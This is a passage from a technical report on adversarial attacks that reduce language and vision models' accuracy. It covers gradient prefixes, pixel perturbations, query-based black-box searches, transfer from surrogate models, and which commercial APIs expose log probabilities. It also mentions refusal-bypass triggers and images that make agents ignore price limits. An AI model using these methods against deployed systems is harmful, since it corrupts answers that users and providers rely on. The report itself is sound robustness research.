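| Model | Form of reasoning | Starting model | Clean accuracy | 3-token prefix | 5-token prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Text | | 40.67% | 30.22% | 25.33% |
| CODI | Vectors | Llama-3.2-1B | 56.00% | 7.78% | 3.89% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Text | | 77.33% | 60.67% | 61.44% |
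| CoLaR | Vectors | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 27.33% | 0.67% | 0.22% |
| PCCoT | Vectors | GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 48.33% | 2.67% | 1.11% |
| SIM-CoT | Vectors | GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 42.67% | 1.00% | 0.89% |
| RoT | Vectors | Qwen3-VL-2B | 24.33% | 8.00% | 4.22% |

The fairest comparison is between CODI and Llama-3.2-1B, since CODI's developers started from that model. CODI did better on unaltered problems, but adding five tokens made it lose 93% of its correct answers, compared with 38% for Llama-3.2-1B. CoLaR and the DeepSeek model are a similar pair. The models ranked in the same order on two easier sets of mathematics problems. On MultiArith, for instance, CODI's accuracy fell from 98% to 7%, while the DeepSeek model's fell from 98% to 95%.

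Some of this gap may come from the attack rather than the models. In a latent model, every step between the prefix and the answer is differentiable, so backpropagation can trace the prefix's influence through all of them. A model that reasons in text chooses a token at each step, which is not differentiable, so the gradient misses much of the prefix's effect on the written reasoning and gives the attacker a worse shortlist. A longer search might therefore lower the text models' accuracy further. But a weaker attack on the text models is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Chen and colleagues also saw larger losses in the latent models when they added fixed, irrelevant sentences without using gradients.

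### Why numbers do so much damage

Many of the successful prefixes that Chen and colleagues found contained numbers. Numerical tokens appeared in 70% of the five-token prefixes against CODI on GSM8K, but in only 0.9% of those against Llama-3.2-1B. When they repeated the attack on CODI with all numerical tokens removed from the vocabulary, accuracy fell from 56% to 26%, compared with 7.78% when the full vocabulary was available. (The 7.78% figure matches the three-token result above, so this test seems to have used three-token prefixes.) Numerical tokens thus account for about 18 of the 48 points lost, and the attack can cause the remaining 30-point loss without them.

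For one problem about library fines, Chen and colleagues converted CODI's latent tokens back into the ordinary tokens they most resembled. Without a prefix, the first latent token resembled "4", the correct fine for eight books at 50 cents each. A prefix without numbers left this almost unchanged. With a numerical prefix, the first latent token resembled three-digit numbers such as 467, which have nothing to do with the problem. The model had apparently used the number in the prefix as if it were one of the quantities in the question. This is a single example, but it fits the results of the control.

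A number in front of a mathematics problem might also change the correct answer. Chen and colleagues checked for this by asking another language model, Qwen3.5-4B, whether each prefix could do so. It flagged 4 of the 596 three-token prefixes on GSM8K across the five latent models, and none of the five-token prefixes. A model with four billion weights could miss some cases, but a few stray tokens seldom change the answer to an intact question.

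### Exchanging the reasoning

An attack could corrupt the model's reasoning, or it could push the model directly toward a wrong answer, with the reasoning having no effect. To distinguish these possibilities, Chen and colleagues gave the model the original problem with the latent tokens from the attacked version, then the attacked problem with the latent tokens from the original. For comparison, they also swapped the written reasoning of Qwen3-0.6B, a small model.

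| Model | Original problem, original reasoning | Original problem, attacked reasoning | Attacked problem, attacked reasoning | Attacked problem, original reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B (text) | 70.67% | 35.33% | 32.33% | 70.33% |
| CoLaR | 27.33% | 1.00% | 0.00% | 25.33% |
| PCCoT | 48.33% | 25.00% | 0.33% | 30.33% |
| SIM-CoT | 42.67% | 10.67% | 0.67% | 23.67% |
| CODI | 56.00% | 33.00% | 2.67% | 25.67% |
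| RoT | 24.33% | 23.67% | 0.67% | 1.00% |

In CoLaR, the attack works almost entirely through the latent tokens. Restoring the original ones while leaving the prefix in the prompt raises accuracy from zero to 25.33%, close to its level before the attack. RoT's accuracy hardly depends on which latent tokens it gets, so the prefix must affect its answers in some other way. CODI falls between the two, since restoring its original latent tokens recovers 23 of the 53 points it lost.

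Qwen3-0.6B lost 54% of its correct answers, far more than the other two text models did in the main test, which counts against the claim that reasoning in text protects a model. Its accuracy returned to 70.33% when it received its original reasoning, so all of the loss came through the written reasoning. Chen and colleagues suggest that written steps give a model a chance to notice an early mistake, but a model may also follow a wrong written step to a wrong answer.

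### Questions about images

When a model accepts images, an attacker can make small changes to the image and leave the text alone. Chen and colleagues attacked three latent reasoning models for visual questions (LVR, Monet and SkiLa) and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the text-reasoning model they were all developed from. They used projected gradient descent with 50 steps and a bound of 4/255, so a pixel value of 100 on the usual 0 to 255 scale could become anything from 96 to 104, a change that people barely notice. They aimed to make a chosen wrong answer more probable at the last punctuation mark of the question, just before the latent reasoning begins.

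As a control, they added random noise that moved every pixel value up or down by the full 4/255. They drew 50 random patterns for each image and counted a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly under all 50. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, accuracy under all 50 random patterns, and accuracy under attack. The columns are three visual question sets, with 100 to 150 questions sampled from each.

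| Model | V* | MMVP | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (text) | 42.00% / 29.00% / 8.67% | 72.67% / 54.00% / 10.89% | 56.00% / 30.00% / 18.33% |
| LVR | 72.00% / 64.00% / 0.33% | 70.67% / 58.67% / 3.33% | 62.00% / 53.00% / 11.33% |
| Monet | 70.00% / 61.00% / 3.33% | 68.67% / 60.00% / 3.78% | 59.00% / 51.00% / 8.67% |
| SkiLa | 73.00% / 64.00% / 6.33% | 68.67% / 47.33% / 1.78% | 55.00% / 35.00% / 5.00% |

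On V*, which tests how well a model finds details in large images, the attack cut LVR's accuracy from 72.00% to 0.33%. The random patterns were at least as large as the attack's changes, yet with 50 attempts they turned only 8 of LVR's 72 correct answers into wrong ones. A single random pattern left 97% of the correct answers unchanged on average. The random changes mostly cancel out, as Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about linear models predicts.

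Reasoning in text offered less protection in these image tests than in the mathematics tests. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reasons in text, lost 79% of its correct answers on V* and 85% on MMVP, compared with over 99% and 95% for LVR. An attacker who can adjust hundreds of thousands of pixel values has far more freedom than one who can choose five tokens, and doesn't have to round the result to a word.

Swapping latent tokens also gave a different result from the one in mathematics. LVR scored 72% on unaltered V* images whether it received its own latent tokens, those from the attacked image or zeros. On attacked images it scored zero in all three cases, so its latent tokens contributed nothing to its answers on this test. In SkiLa, the latent tokens for different MMVP questions were almost identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. Chen and colleagues suggest that these models' answers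 are fixed before the latent reasoning starts, which would explain why the reasoning can't undo the attack's effect on the answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers did depend on its written reasoning. On attacked MMStar images, its original written reasoning raised accuracy from 18% to 52%, close to its clean score of 56%.

Altered images can also make longer answers worse. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) used gradients to alter images so that a model described them badly in one language, and the model's descriptions in other languages also got worse.

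### Code, translation and larger models

There appear to be no published results from 2026 in which a direct gradient attack made a language model write incorrect code and researchers measured the loss in accuracy. The nearest work measures something else:

- *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) uses gradients to rename identifiers so that a search engine for code ranks a harmful or irrelevant snippet highly. The renamed code still runs as before, and the error is in the ranking. The gradients come from a surrogate model.
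- *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) covers models with up to 120 billion weights, but its changes to the prompts are random, and it focuses on whether the resulting code is secure.
- *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* (2026) considers attackers who try to cause functional errors, but only ones who have no access to gradients.

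The same gap seems to exist for text translation. The closest result is for speech translation, where *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) altered audio recordings so that a model produced a chosen output. Success depended strongly on the language being translated into and hardly at all on the speaker's language.

Direct results on large models are also scarce. The largest model in the experiments above is LLaMA-13B, which Zhou and colleagues attacked through the examples in its prompt, and the largest in the 2026 experiments has about seven billion weights. Results on bigger models may exist, but these experiments don't directly measure how much accuracy a current leading model would lose to an attacker with its weights.

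### The main results side by side

| Task | Model | What the attacker could change | Questions or texts tested | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | Recurrent network, 2019 | Three added words, the same for every review | Positive reviews in the test set | 86.2% | 29.1% |
| News topics | BERT, 2021 | Any number of tokens, with penalties for lost meaning | 1,000 | 95.1% | 2.5% |
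| Film reviews, average of two labels | LLaMA-3.1-8B | A few tokens in each of eight examples | 1,000 | 89.2% | 50.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Mistral-7B | Eight typos | Full test set | 43.7% | 19.2% |
| Reasoning tasks (BBH) | Mistral-7B | Eight typos | 50 per topic | 50.0% | 34.6% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | Mistral-7B | Eight typos | 50 per topic | 54.6% | 42.7% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Llama-3.2-1B | Five added tokens | 300 | 40.67% | 25.33% |
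| School mathematics (GSM8K) | CODI | Five added tokens | 300 | 56.00% | 3.89% |
| Visual questions (V*) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Every pixel value, by up to 4/255 | 100 | 42.00% | 8.67% |
| Visual questions (V*) | LVR | Every pixel value, by up to 4/255 | 100 | 72.00% | 0.33% |

The size of the drop is not a sound basis for ranking these models or tasks, because the attacks worked under different limits. Eight typos, five free tokens and a slight change to every pixel can't be measured on a common scale, and the choice of limit can matter more than the choice of model. On a second set of film reviews, Zhou and colleagues used the same type of attack on LLaMA-3.1-8B with two prompt sizes. Accuracy on negative reviews fell from 91.9% to 87.8% when the prompt had two examples, and from 91.4% to zero when it had eight.

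The attacks also differed in their goals and in how much effort went into each search. Guo and colleagues accepted any wrong label, Chen and colleagues aimed for one chosen wrong answer, and Gan and colleagues tried to make the model decline to answer.

A model's clean accuracy is the most it can lose. BERT lost 92.6 points on news topics, but Mistral-7B could lose at most 43.7 on GSM8K. The attack success rate is a better measure, but it doesn't account for guessing, which gives about 50% accuracy on film reviews, 25% on MMLU and almost 0% on GSM8K.

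Small samples add uncertainty. With 100 images, a clean accuracy of 42% has a standard error of about 5 points. With 300 problems, CODI's 56% has a standard error of about 3 points. The variation that Chen and colleagues report between their three runs doesn't include this sampling error, because it reflects only the randomness of the attack on the same questions. The gap of more than 20 points between CODI and Llama-3.2-1B under attack is too large for sampling error to explain, but a difference of a few points between two image models could easily disappear with another sample.

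## What can an attacker do with only scores or answers?

Backpropagation needs the model's weights, but an attacker without them can still learn how a change in the input affects the output by sending the model both versions and comparing the results. Providers charge for each text sent, called a query, and limit how fast users can send them, so these attackers try to use as few queries as possible.

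### Estimating a slope from queries

The standard way to estimate a derivative without calculus is a finite difference. The attacker raises one input number by a small amount $h$, then lowers it by the same amount, and divides the difference between the two losses by $2h$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h\,u_i) - L(x - h\,u_i)}{2h}$$

Here $u_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. This version, the central difference, takes two queries per number. Ten tokens with embeddings of 4,096 numbers each have 40,960 numbers, so one gradient takes 81,920 queries, and an attack of 100 steps would need about 8.2 million. An attacker with the weights could compute the same gradient with one forward and one backward pass.

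The attacker can use fewer queries by shifting all 40,960 numbers at once in a random direction. Two queries then give the slope along that direction. A random direction in so many dimensions is nearly at right angles to the gradient, with a typical cosine of about 0.005, so the attacker has to combine many such slopes to get a useful estimate.

Both methods also require an interface that accepts vectors, and an ordinary text interface does not. Practical attacks therefore compare whole edited texts. This lets the attacker measure the true effect of a swap, which a gradient only estimates. But each query tests one swap, while a gradient gives estimates for hundreds of thousands, so the attacker needs another way to choose which words to replace and with what.

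### Deleting words to find the important ones

With score access, the attacker can delete each word in turn and see how far the probability of the correct answer falls. The importance of word $t_n$ in text $x$ is

$$I(t_n) = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \text{ without } t_n)$$

where $y$ is the correct answer. For "The acting was superb", the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Deleted word | Probability of "positive" | Importance |
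|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | |
| The | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| acting | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| was | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| superb | 0.41 | 0.31 |

Based on these five queries, the attacker starts with "superb". The attacker uses two more queries to try "terrific", which lowers the probability to 0.62, and "stunning", which lowers it to 0.39. The attacker keeps "stunning" and, if the model still answers "positive", moves on to "acting". SECA, the rewording attack described earlier, also keeps changes that move the probabilities in the right direction, but it rewrites whole questions.

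Deletion can mislead the attacker when words have similar meanings. If a review calls a film both "superb" and "brilliant", deleting either word may barely change the probability, so both look unimportant even though replacing both would change the answer. Deletion also measures how much a word contributes, not how much damage its best replacement could do.

### Training the attacker on the target's scores

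Many attacks take their replacement words from the same fixed source, such as a list of synonyms, for every target model. *RL-ATTACK* instead trains a network to propose replacements that work against a particular target. The network is BERT with the output layer that predicts missing words, and training changes only about 0.6 million of its 109.5 million weights.

During training, the network replaces tokens at random positions in a text $x$ to make an altered text $x'$, and the target scores both. The reward is the drop in the target's probability for the correct label:

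$$r = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x')$$

The network then adjusts its own weights, $\phi$, to make well-rewarded replacements more likely. For a batch of $b$ texts, the direction of the adjustment is

$$\frac{1}{b} \sum_{i=1}^{b} r_i \, \nabla_\phi \log A_\phi(x'_i \mid x_i)$$

where $A_\phi(x'_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the network gives to the replacements it made. This method, called policy gradient, does use a gradient, but it is the gradient of the attacker's network. The target supplies only the number $r_i$, so the attacker never needs its weights.

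To attack a new text, the trained network ranks the tokens by how much deleting each one changes the target's confidence, then selects the top three. It proposes 40 replacements for each, and the attacker tries them, keeping those that lower the correct label's probability most, until the label changes or the queries run out. In this report's terms, the attack requires score access because it uses the target's confidence in training, ranking and substitution, although Chen and colleagues call it "black-box".

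The targets were BERT classifiers for natural language inference, and the attack changed only the hypothesis. Each cell below gives accuracy under attack, with the average number of queries per text in brackets. The two MNLI rows differ in whether the test texts come from the same kinds of sources as the training texts.

| Dataset | RL-ATTACK | Same network without training | TextFooler | BERT-ATTACK |
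|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.0% (13) | 5.7% (18) | 4.0% (60) | 5.7% (16) |
| MNLI, matched | 0.9% (15) | 3.0% (14) | 9.6% (78) | 7.9% (19) |
| MNLI, mismatched | 0.8% (16) | 2.1% (32) | 8.3% (86) | 7.0% (24) |

Chen and colleagues don't report clean accuracy, so the exact drop in accuracy is unknown. For comparison, the BERT classifier that Guo and colleagues attacked had a clean accuracy of 84.6% on MNLI.

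Training the network contributed only a small part of the drop in accuracy. The untrained version already cut the classifiers' accuracy to between 2% and 6%, and training lowered it by another 1.3 to 3.7 points. The query counts exclude queries used for training. An attacker who has to train against a paid service would need to spread the cost of those queries over many texts.

Some of the errors may not be real, because an edit can change the correct answer. The design allows a second reward for keeping the meaning, but Chen and colleagues switched it off in these runs. The average sentence similarity between original and altered texts was 0.65 to 0.73, and nobody relabelled the altered texts. Many edits keep the meaning, such as one that turned "people." into "peopleg". But a hypothesis is often a single short sentence, and replacing an important word can easily change whether it follows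 from the premise.

### Which scores commercial interfaces return

Scores are harder to get now than they were a few years ago. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference describes an option to return the log probability of each token in the answer, along with up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. That is enough to attack a film-review classifier, as long as both "positive" and "negative" stay among the top 20. OpenAI's newer Responses interface has a similar option.

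However, according to the reference, support for its settings differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models. The documentation of AI SDK, a software library for calling models from many providers, states that GPT-6 and later models don't support log probabilities. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers who tested the previous generation reported getting log probabilities from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but requests for several alternatives per position often failed with a server error. The code they posted had reasoning switched off.

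In July 2025, Google began returning probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives from Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud service (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). A developer posting on a Google forum as J_Kvt later found that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them but two newer models did not (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). A reply on the forum described the omission as intended for all 3.X models.

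Anthropic has a compatibility layer that lets developers call its Claude models with OpenAI's software. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer ignores requests for log probabilities and always leaves that field of the response empty, for every model.

Attackers have also used other values that providers expose, such as the losses reported during fine-tuning. But for the newest models from these three companies, an attacker should generally expect to see only the answer.

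### Counting answers

An attacker who sees only answers can estimate a probability by asking the same question many times, if the model picks its words at random. With 100 answers and a true probability of 0.72, the estimate has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. To detect a small improvement, such as the difference between 0.72 and 0.70, with reasonable confidence, the attacker needs about 4,000 answers to each version of the question. If the model gives the correct answer 99.99% of the time, even thousands of answers may show no variation.

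Interface settings affect how practical this is. The OpenAI reference allows up to 128 answers per request, while the compatibility layer for Claude returns one. For Claude 4.7 and later models, that layer also rejects the temperatures below 1 that would make answers less random. So an attacker who sees a wrong answer from one of these models has to repeat the question to find out whether the edit caused it.

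### Asking the model how sure it is

A chat model can also state its confidence. In *Confidence Elicitation*, Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) used that statement in place of the missing probability. They tested the chat models Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on film reviews (SST-2), news topics (AG News) and yes-or-no questions that require several facts to answer (StrategyQA).

The attack first prompts the model for several guesses at the answer, 20 for the reviews and news items and 6 for StrategyQA. It then uses a second prompt to have the model rate its confidence in each guess as "Highest", "High", "Medium", "Low" or "Lowest". Each guess adds one point to its label, plus one to five more for confidence, from "Lowest" to "Highest". A label's score is its points divided by one more than the total for all labels.

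Suppose the model guesses that a review is "positive" with "Highest" confidence, "positive" again with "Medium" and "negative" with "Low". "Positive" gets 6 + 4 = 10 points and "negative" gets 3. The extra point brings the total to 14, so "positive" scores 10/14, or about 0.71.

The attacker then chooses up to five words at random and tries synonyms for each, keeping a replacement if it lowers the score of the correct label. In one published example, Llama-3-8B gave a "negative" score of 0.13 to a review that called a film a "refreshingly serious look at young women". Changing "refreshingly" to "blithely" raised the score to 0.33, but the answer stayed "positive". Changing "look" to "heed" raised it to 0.78, and the answer became "negative".

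Formento and colleagues compared their attack with SSPAttack, which uses only the model's labels:

| Model | Task | Clean accuracy | Under attack, using stated confidence | Under attack, SSPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | SST-2 | 90.6% | 72.7% | 81.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | AG News | 61.6% | 43.1% | 45.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | StrategyQA | 60.2% | 32.7% | 42.3% |
| Mistral-7B | SST-2 | 87.9% | 71.8% | 75.3% |
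| Mistral-7B | AG News | 66.0% | 40.8% | 52.5% |
| Mistral-7B | StrategyQA | 59.9% | 36.2% | 41.1% |

The attack's success rates ranged from 18% to 46%. A third method, which substituted words without feedback, succeeded on at most 3.6% of texts. Using the stated confidence also reduced the number of queries, with successful attacks taking 11 to 43 on average, compared with 20 to 159 for SSPAttack.

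The highest success rates, on StrategyQA, need cautious interpretation because the models' uncertain answers were probably easy to overturn. Guessing gives about 50% on yes-or-no questions, and both models started only about 10 points above that. Stated confidence was also a poor guide on StrategyQA. Llama-3-8B's confidence scored 0.66 there and 0.97 on SST-2, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some alterations may also have changed the correct answer. Formento and colleagues counted any altered text with a sentence similarity of at least 0.84 as valid, which allowed the phrase "blithely serious heed" even though it no longer clearly praises the film.

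Stated confidence can also replace probability in the deletion ranking. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, adapted TextFooler and TextBugger this way, using the percentage the model gives alongside its answer. They wanted only to lower the confidence, but their attacks also changed many correct answers, up to all of them in the most vulnerable setting. They point out that lowering stated confidence may not produce a wrong answer, because a model can state a confidence of 40% and still answer correctly. If an attacker lowers the real probability of the correct label far enough, however, another label must overtake it.

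### Searching with labels alone

Some targets return only a label, and most edits leave it unchanged. The usual solution, known as hard-label search, is to replace many words at once until the label is wrong, then restore the original meaning step by step, querying the target after each step to check that the label is still wrong.

Whether such an attack succeeds depends largely on its first step. Chen and colleagues tested four attacks of this kind on inference, with 1,000 queries per text. On each of the three datasets, all four attacks reduced accuracy to the same level (1.3%, 2.9% and 1.7%), though their texts differed in how close they stayed to the originals. The accuracies probably match because the attacks share the first step and use the remaining queries only to improve the wording.

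Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, start from the original text and look for a small group of words that holds the label in place, which they call a pivot set. (This is not the group behind SECA.) To test a group of words $S$, the attacker keeps those words, randomly replaces others with a placeholder for an unknown word, and checks whether the label stays the same. The share of random versions that keep the label is

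$$p_S = P\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ keeps every word in } S\big)$$

where $f$ gives the model's label, $x$ is the original text and $z$ is a randomly altered version. If "superb" alone keeps the label "positive" in 9 of 10 versions, while "acting" does so in 5 of 10, the attacker has a graded measure of importance built entirely from labels.

The attack has four stages:

1. The attacker replaces random words throughout the text. If the label almost never changes, the attacker abandons that text and saves the remaining queries.
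2. Starting from an empty set, the attacker adds the word that gives the highest $p_S$, then repeats this until $p_S$ is above a chosen threshold. For a review that began "shaping one great character", "great" was the best single word but fell short, and "great" with "character" was enough.
3. The attacker replaces the pivot words with near-synonyms, chosen to keep the sentence as similar as possible to the original.
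4. If the label is still correct and queries remain, the attacker moves on to the other words in order of their estimated importance.

Ten versions per candidate would quickly use up a small query budget, so in the second stage the attacker treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. Here, each candidate set is a machine and each query is a play. The attacker keeps a confidence interval for every candidate's $p_S$ and directs queries to the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. A cap on this stage leaves part of the budget for substitutions.

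With 100 queries per text, Liang and colleagues report these attack success rates:

| Model | Yelp | Yahoo | MR | Amazon | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 9.7% | 39.7% | 47.5% | 15.5% | 30.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on the task | 3.9% | 46.2% | 32.1% | 6.5% | 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, not trained on the task | 16.1% | 93.5% | 44.1% | 21.8% | 52.6% |
| Gemma 3, not trained on the task | 39.8% | 88.7% | 62.2% | 34.9% | 54.6% |

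Yelp and Amazon contain reviews of businesses and products, Yahoo contains questions to sort by topic, and MR and SST-2 contain short passages from film reviews. Training Qwen2.5 on the task made it harder to fool on all five datasets. The low attack success rates on Yelp are probably due to its long reviews, since 100 queries are few for ranking so many words and a long review usually contains more than one reason for its verdict.

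The pivot search raises the success rate modestly. Against an older recurrent classifier, choosing words at random instead lowered the rate from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp and from 50.6% to 46% on MR. One reason may be that keeping the pivot words is enough to preserve the label, but changing them may not change the label if other words support it. On Amazon reviews, LimeAttack, which scores each word separately, fooled the untrained Qwen2.5 more often than PivotAttack did (23.7% vs. 21.8%).

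Liang and colleagues tested budgets from 50 to 500 queries. On MR, with the version of Qwen2.5 trained on the task, PivotAttack's lead over the other attacks grew with the budget, because more queries gave better estimates of $p_S$. Against BERT inference classifiers, PivotAttack with 100 queries succeeded on 25.8% of SNLI texts and about half of MNLI texts. RL-ATTACK reduced the accuracy of such classifiers to almost zero with far fewer queries per text, but it had access to their scores, and its replacements did not have to be synonyms.

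## Do attacks built on one model work on another?

An attacker who sees only a model's answers can avoid most queries to that model by searching for an attack on a different one. Such transfer attacks vary widely in how well they work. In 2024, eight typos chosen using a model with seven billion weights lowered ChatGPT's score on school mathematics by 14 points. In 2026, altered images fooled one visual model on almost every question, but a closely related model was still 97% accurate on the same images.

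### From the surrogate to the target

The attacker runs a gradient search such as GCG on a surrogate model with public weights until the surrogate answers wrongly, then sends the resulting text to the target. This may take only one query to the target, but the search uses only the surrogate's loss, so the text may affect the target less. For example, replacing "superb" with "stunning" might cut the surrogate's probability of "positive" from 0.72 to 0.39, but the target's only to 0.68.

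An attack on images can transfer between two models that agree only slightly. In the earlier example of a linear model with 150,528 inputs, a step of 0.007 in the right direction on every input raised the output by 10.5. Suppose a second model has weights of the same size, but their signs match the first model's on only 55% of the inputs. The same perturbation then pushes 55% of the inputs the right way and 45% the wrong way, so the second model's output rises by a tenth as much, or 1.05, compared with about 0.03 for random steps. A text attack that adds five tokens can't add up thousands of small effects, so its success depends on how those particular tokens affect the target model.

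### Why an attack may carry over or fail

Models may share weaknesses because they learned the same misleading patterns from overlapping data. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found a single small perturbation that made an image classifier mislabel most natural images. Such perturbations also worked well on other networks. The researchers attributed the perturbation's effect on so many images to correlations between different parts of a classifier's decision boundary, the surface in input space where the predicted label changes. The same perturbation could then fool a second network if that network's boundary had a similar shape.

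Attacks may also transfer because the models are related. Two models fine-tuned from the same base start with the same weights, and a model trained on another's outputs may copy some of its errors. Models can also share a component, such as an image encoder. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which used altered images to make AI agents ignore price limits, reports a success rate of 82% on CLIP, a widely used image encoder, and 39% to 52% on three other encoders.

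A transfer attack can fail when the surrogate and target models use different tokenizers. A suffix of 10 tokens on the surrogate may become 14 on the target, with embeddings the search never tested. Typo-based attacks may depend less on the exact split, since a misspelling tends to break a word into fragments under any standard tokenizer.

The search can also overfit, which means that it exploits quirks of the surrogate that the target doesn't have. The usual remedy is to attack several surrogates at once by minimizing the sum of their losses:

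$$\min_x \sum_{k=1}^{K} L_k(x)$$

Here $L_k$ is surrogate $k$'s loss on the chosen wrong answer. An input that fools all $K$ models is less likely to rely on a quirk of one. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, images optimized on one surrogate succeeded against GPT-4o 13% or 16% of the time, depending on the surrogate. Using both surrogates raised the rate to 41%, but adding two more raised it by only four percentage points. Standard GCG can combine surrogates only if they share a tokenizer, because it adds up their derivatives for each vocabulary token.

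The surrogate can be a different kind of model from the target. Li (2026), in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, attacked seven open language models that sort records of network traffic into normal activity and types of attack. The surrogate was XGBoost, a set of decision trees that takes the measurements in each record as numbers. When Li changed many measurements at once, using gradients estimated from the surrogate's scores, average success rates ranged from 29% to 69% across five datasets. A greedy search that changed whichever measurement hurt the surrogate's performance most at each step averaged 0.5% to 38%.

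Li attributes the greedy search's poor transfer to overfitting to the surrogate's decision boundary. In one exception that fits this explanation, the greedy edits transferred better than the others (63% vs. 48%) to another tree-based classifier, which agreed with the surrogate on 98% of that dataset's records. But the language models may simply react to almost any change spread over many measurements, since raising the limit on each change from 1% to 50% of a measurement's range added at most 12 percentage points to the average success rates.

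### Typos from Mistral-7B

Gan and colleagues used gradients to choose typos on Mistral-7B, then gave the same misspelled questions to larger models. For ChatGPT and GPT-4, in versions from June 2023, they used 100 questions from each set. The table gives accuracy with no edits, one, four and eight:

| Target | GSM8K | BBH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 33.4% → 32.4% → 26.2% → 24.3% | 51.2% → 47.7% → 40.8% → 36.6% | 53.4% → 50.8% → 48.2% → 43.6% |
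| Vicuna-33B | 38.2% → 35.3% → 26.4% → 22.5% | 52.1% → 49.4% → 42.5% → 38.2% | 59.2% → 56.3% → 51.4% → 47.5% |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 68.5% → 66.7% → 57.9% → 53.4% | 65.6% → 64.0% → 58.3% → 56.4% | 68.4% → 66.1% → 62.1% → 60.2% |
| ChatGPT | 72% → 68% → 62% → 58% | 69% → 68% → 61% → 59% | 67% → 65% → 59% → 56% |
| GPT-4 | 88% → 87% → 84% → 81% | 89% → 89% → 86% → 85% | 86% → 85% → 84% → 82% |

With eight edits on GSM8K, these models lost between 8% and 41% of their correct answers, while Mistral-7B lost 56% under the direct attack.

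Four typos chosen on Mistral-7B lowered Vicuna-33B's accuracy by an average of 9.7 points over the three question sets, while four random typos lowered it by 0.6, so typos in general can't account for these losses. The chosen typos lowered Mistral-7B's own accuracy by 11.9 points, so most of the effect carried over to Vicuna-33B.

Common ancestry doesn't explain which models lost the largest share of their correct answers. Mixtral comes from the same developer as Mistral-7B, but on all three sets it lost a smaller share than either of the Vicuna models, which derive from LLaMA.

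GPT-4 lost the least accuracy, which Gan and colleagues interpret as a sign that it understands misspelled text about as well as people do. It's also possible that other typos, which a search on Mistral-7B couldn't find, would have hurt GPT-4 much more. A transfer test can't show which explanation is right, because a direct attack on the target might still do more damage. With 100 questions per set, losses of two or three points could also be due to chance.

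### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on texts built against smaller models

*DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, includes a larger transfer test. It used five word-changing attacks to create altered texts against three open chat models, then tested the two GPT models on those texts. The tasks came from *Adversarial GLUE* and included judging the sentiment of a film review and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. The table shows average accuracy over six test sets.

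| Texts | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87.6% | 79.1% |
| *Adversarial GLUE*, built against models like BERT | 78.2% | 67.4% |
| Built against StableVicuna-13B | 63.3% | 59.7% |
| Built against Vicuna-13B | 59.0% | 50.4% |
| Built against Alpaca-7B | 55.6% | 49.2% |

Alpaca-7B, the smallest of the three chat models, was the best surrogate. Its developers trained it on GPT-3.5's outputs, so it may have inherited some of GPT-3.5's weaknesses. But the same texts lowered GPT-4's accuracy slightly more than GPT-3.5's (32 points vs. 30), even though Alpaca-7B wasn't trained on GPT-4's outputs.

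Some of the drop may come from texts whose correct answer changed. On the question pairs built against Alpaca, GPT-4 scored 23% and GPT-3.5 scored 25%, although guessing would give about 50%. Both models would score this low if word swaps had turned many pairs of equivalent questions into pairs with different meanings. When Wang and colleagues built *Adversarial GLUE* using similar attacks, people rejected more than half of the texts they read, and the benchmark includes only texts that passed this check. The filter may partly explain the benchmark's smaller accuracy losses, along with the older surrogates.

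The results also provide little evidence about gradient-based attacks specifically, because some of the five attacks, such as TextFooler, don't use gradients. Texts that TextFooler built against Vicuna had an average success rate of 61% on the two GPT models, the highest of any combination of attack and surrogate.

The best evidence on whether gradient-built triggers transfer comes from research on refusals. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested GCG triggers on 13 open models and found that the triggers transferred inconsistently, even between two sizes of the same model.

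### Attacks that hurt one model and spare another

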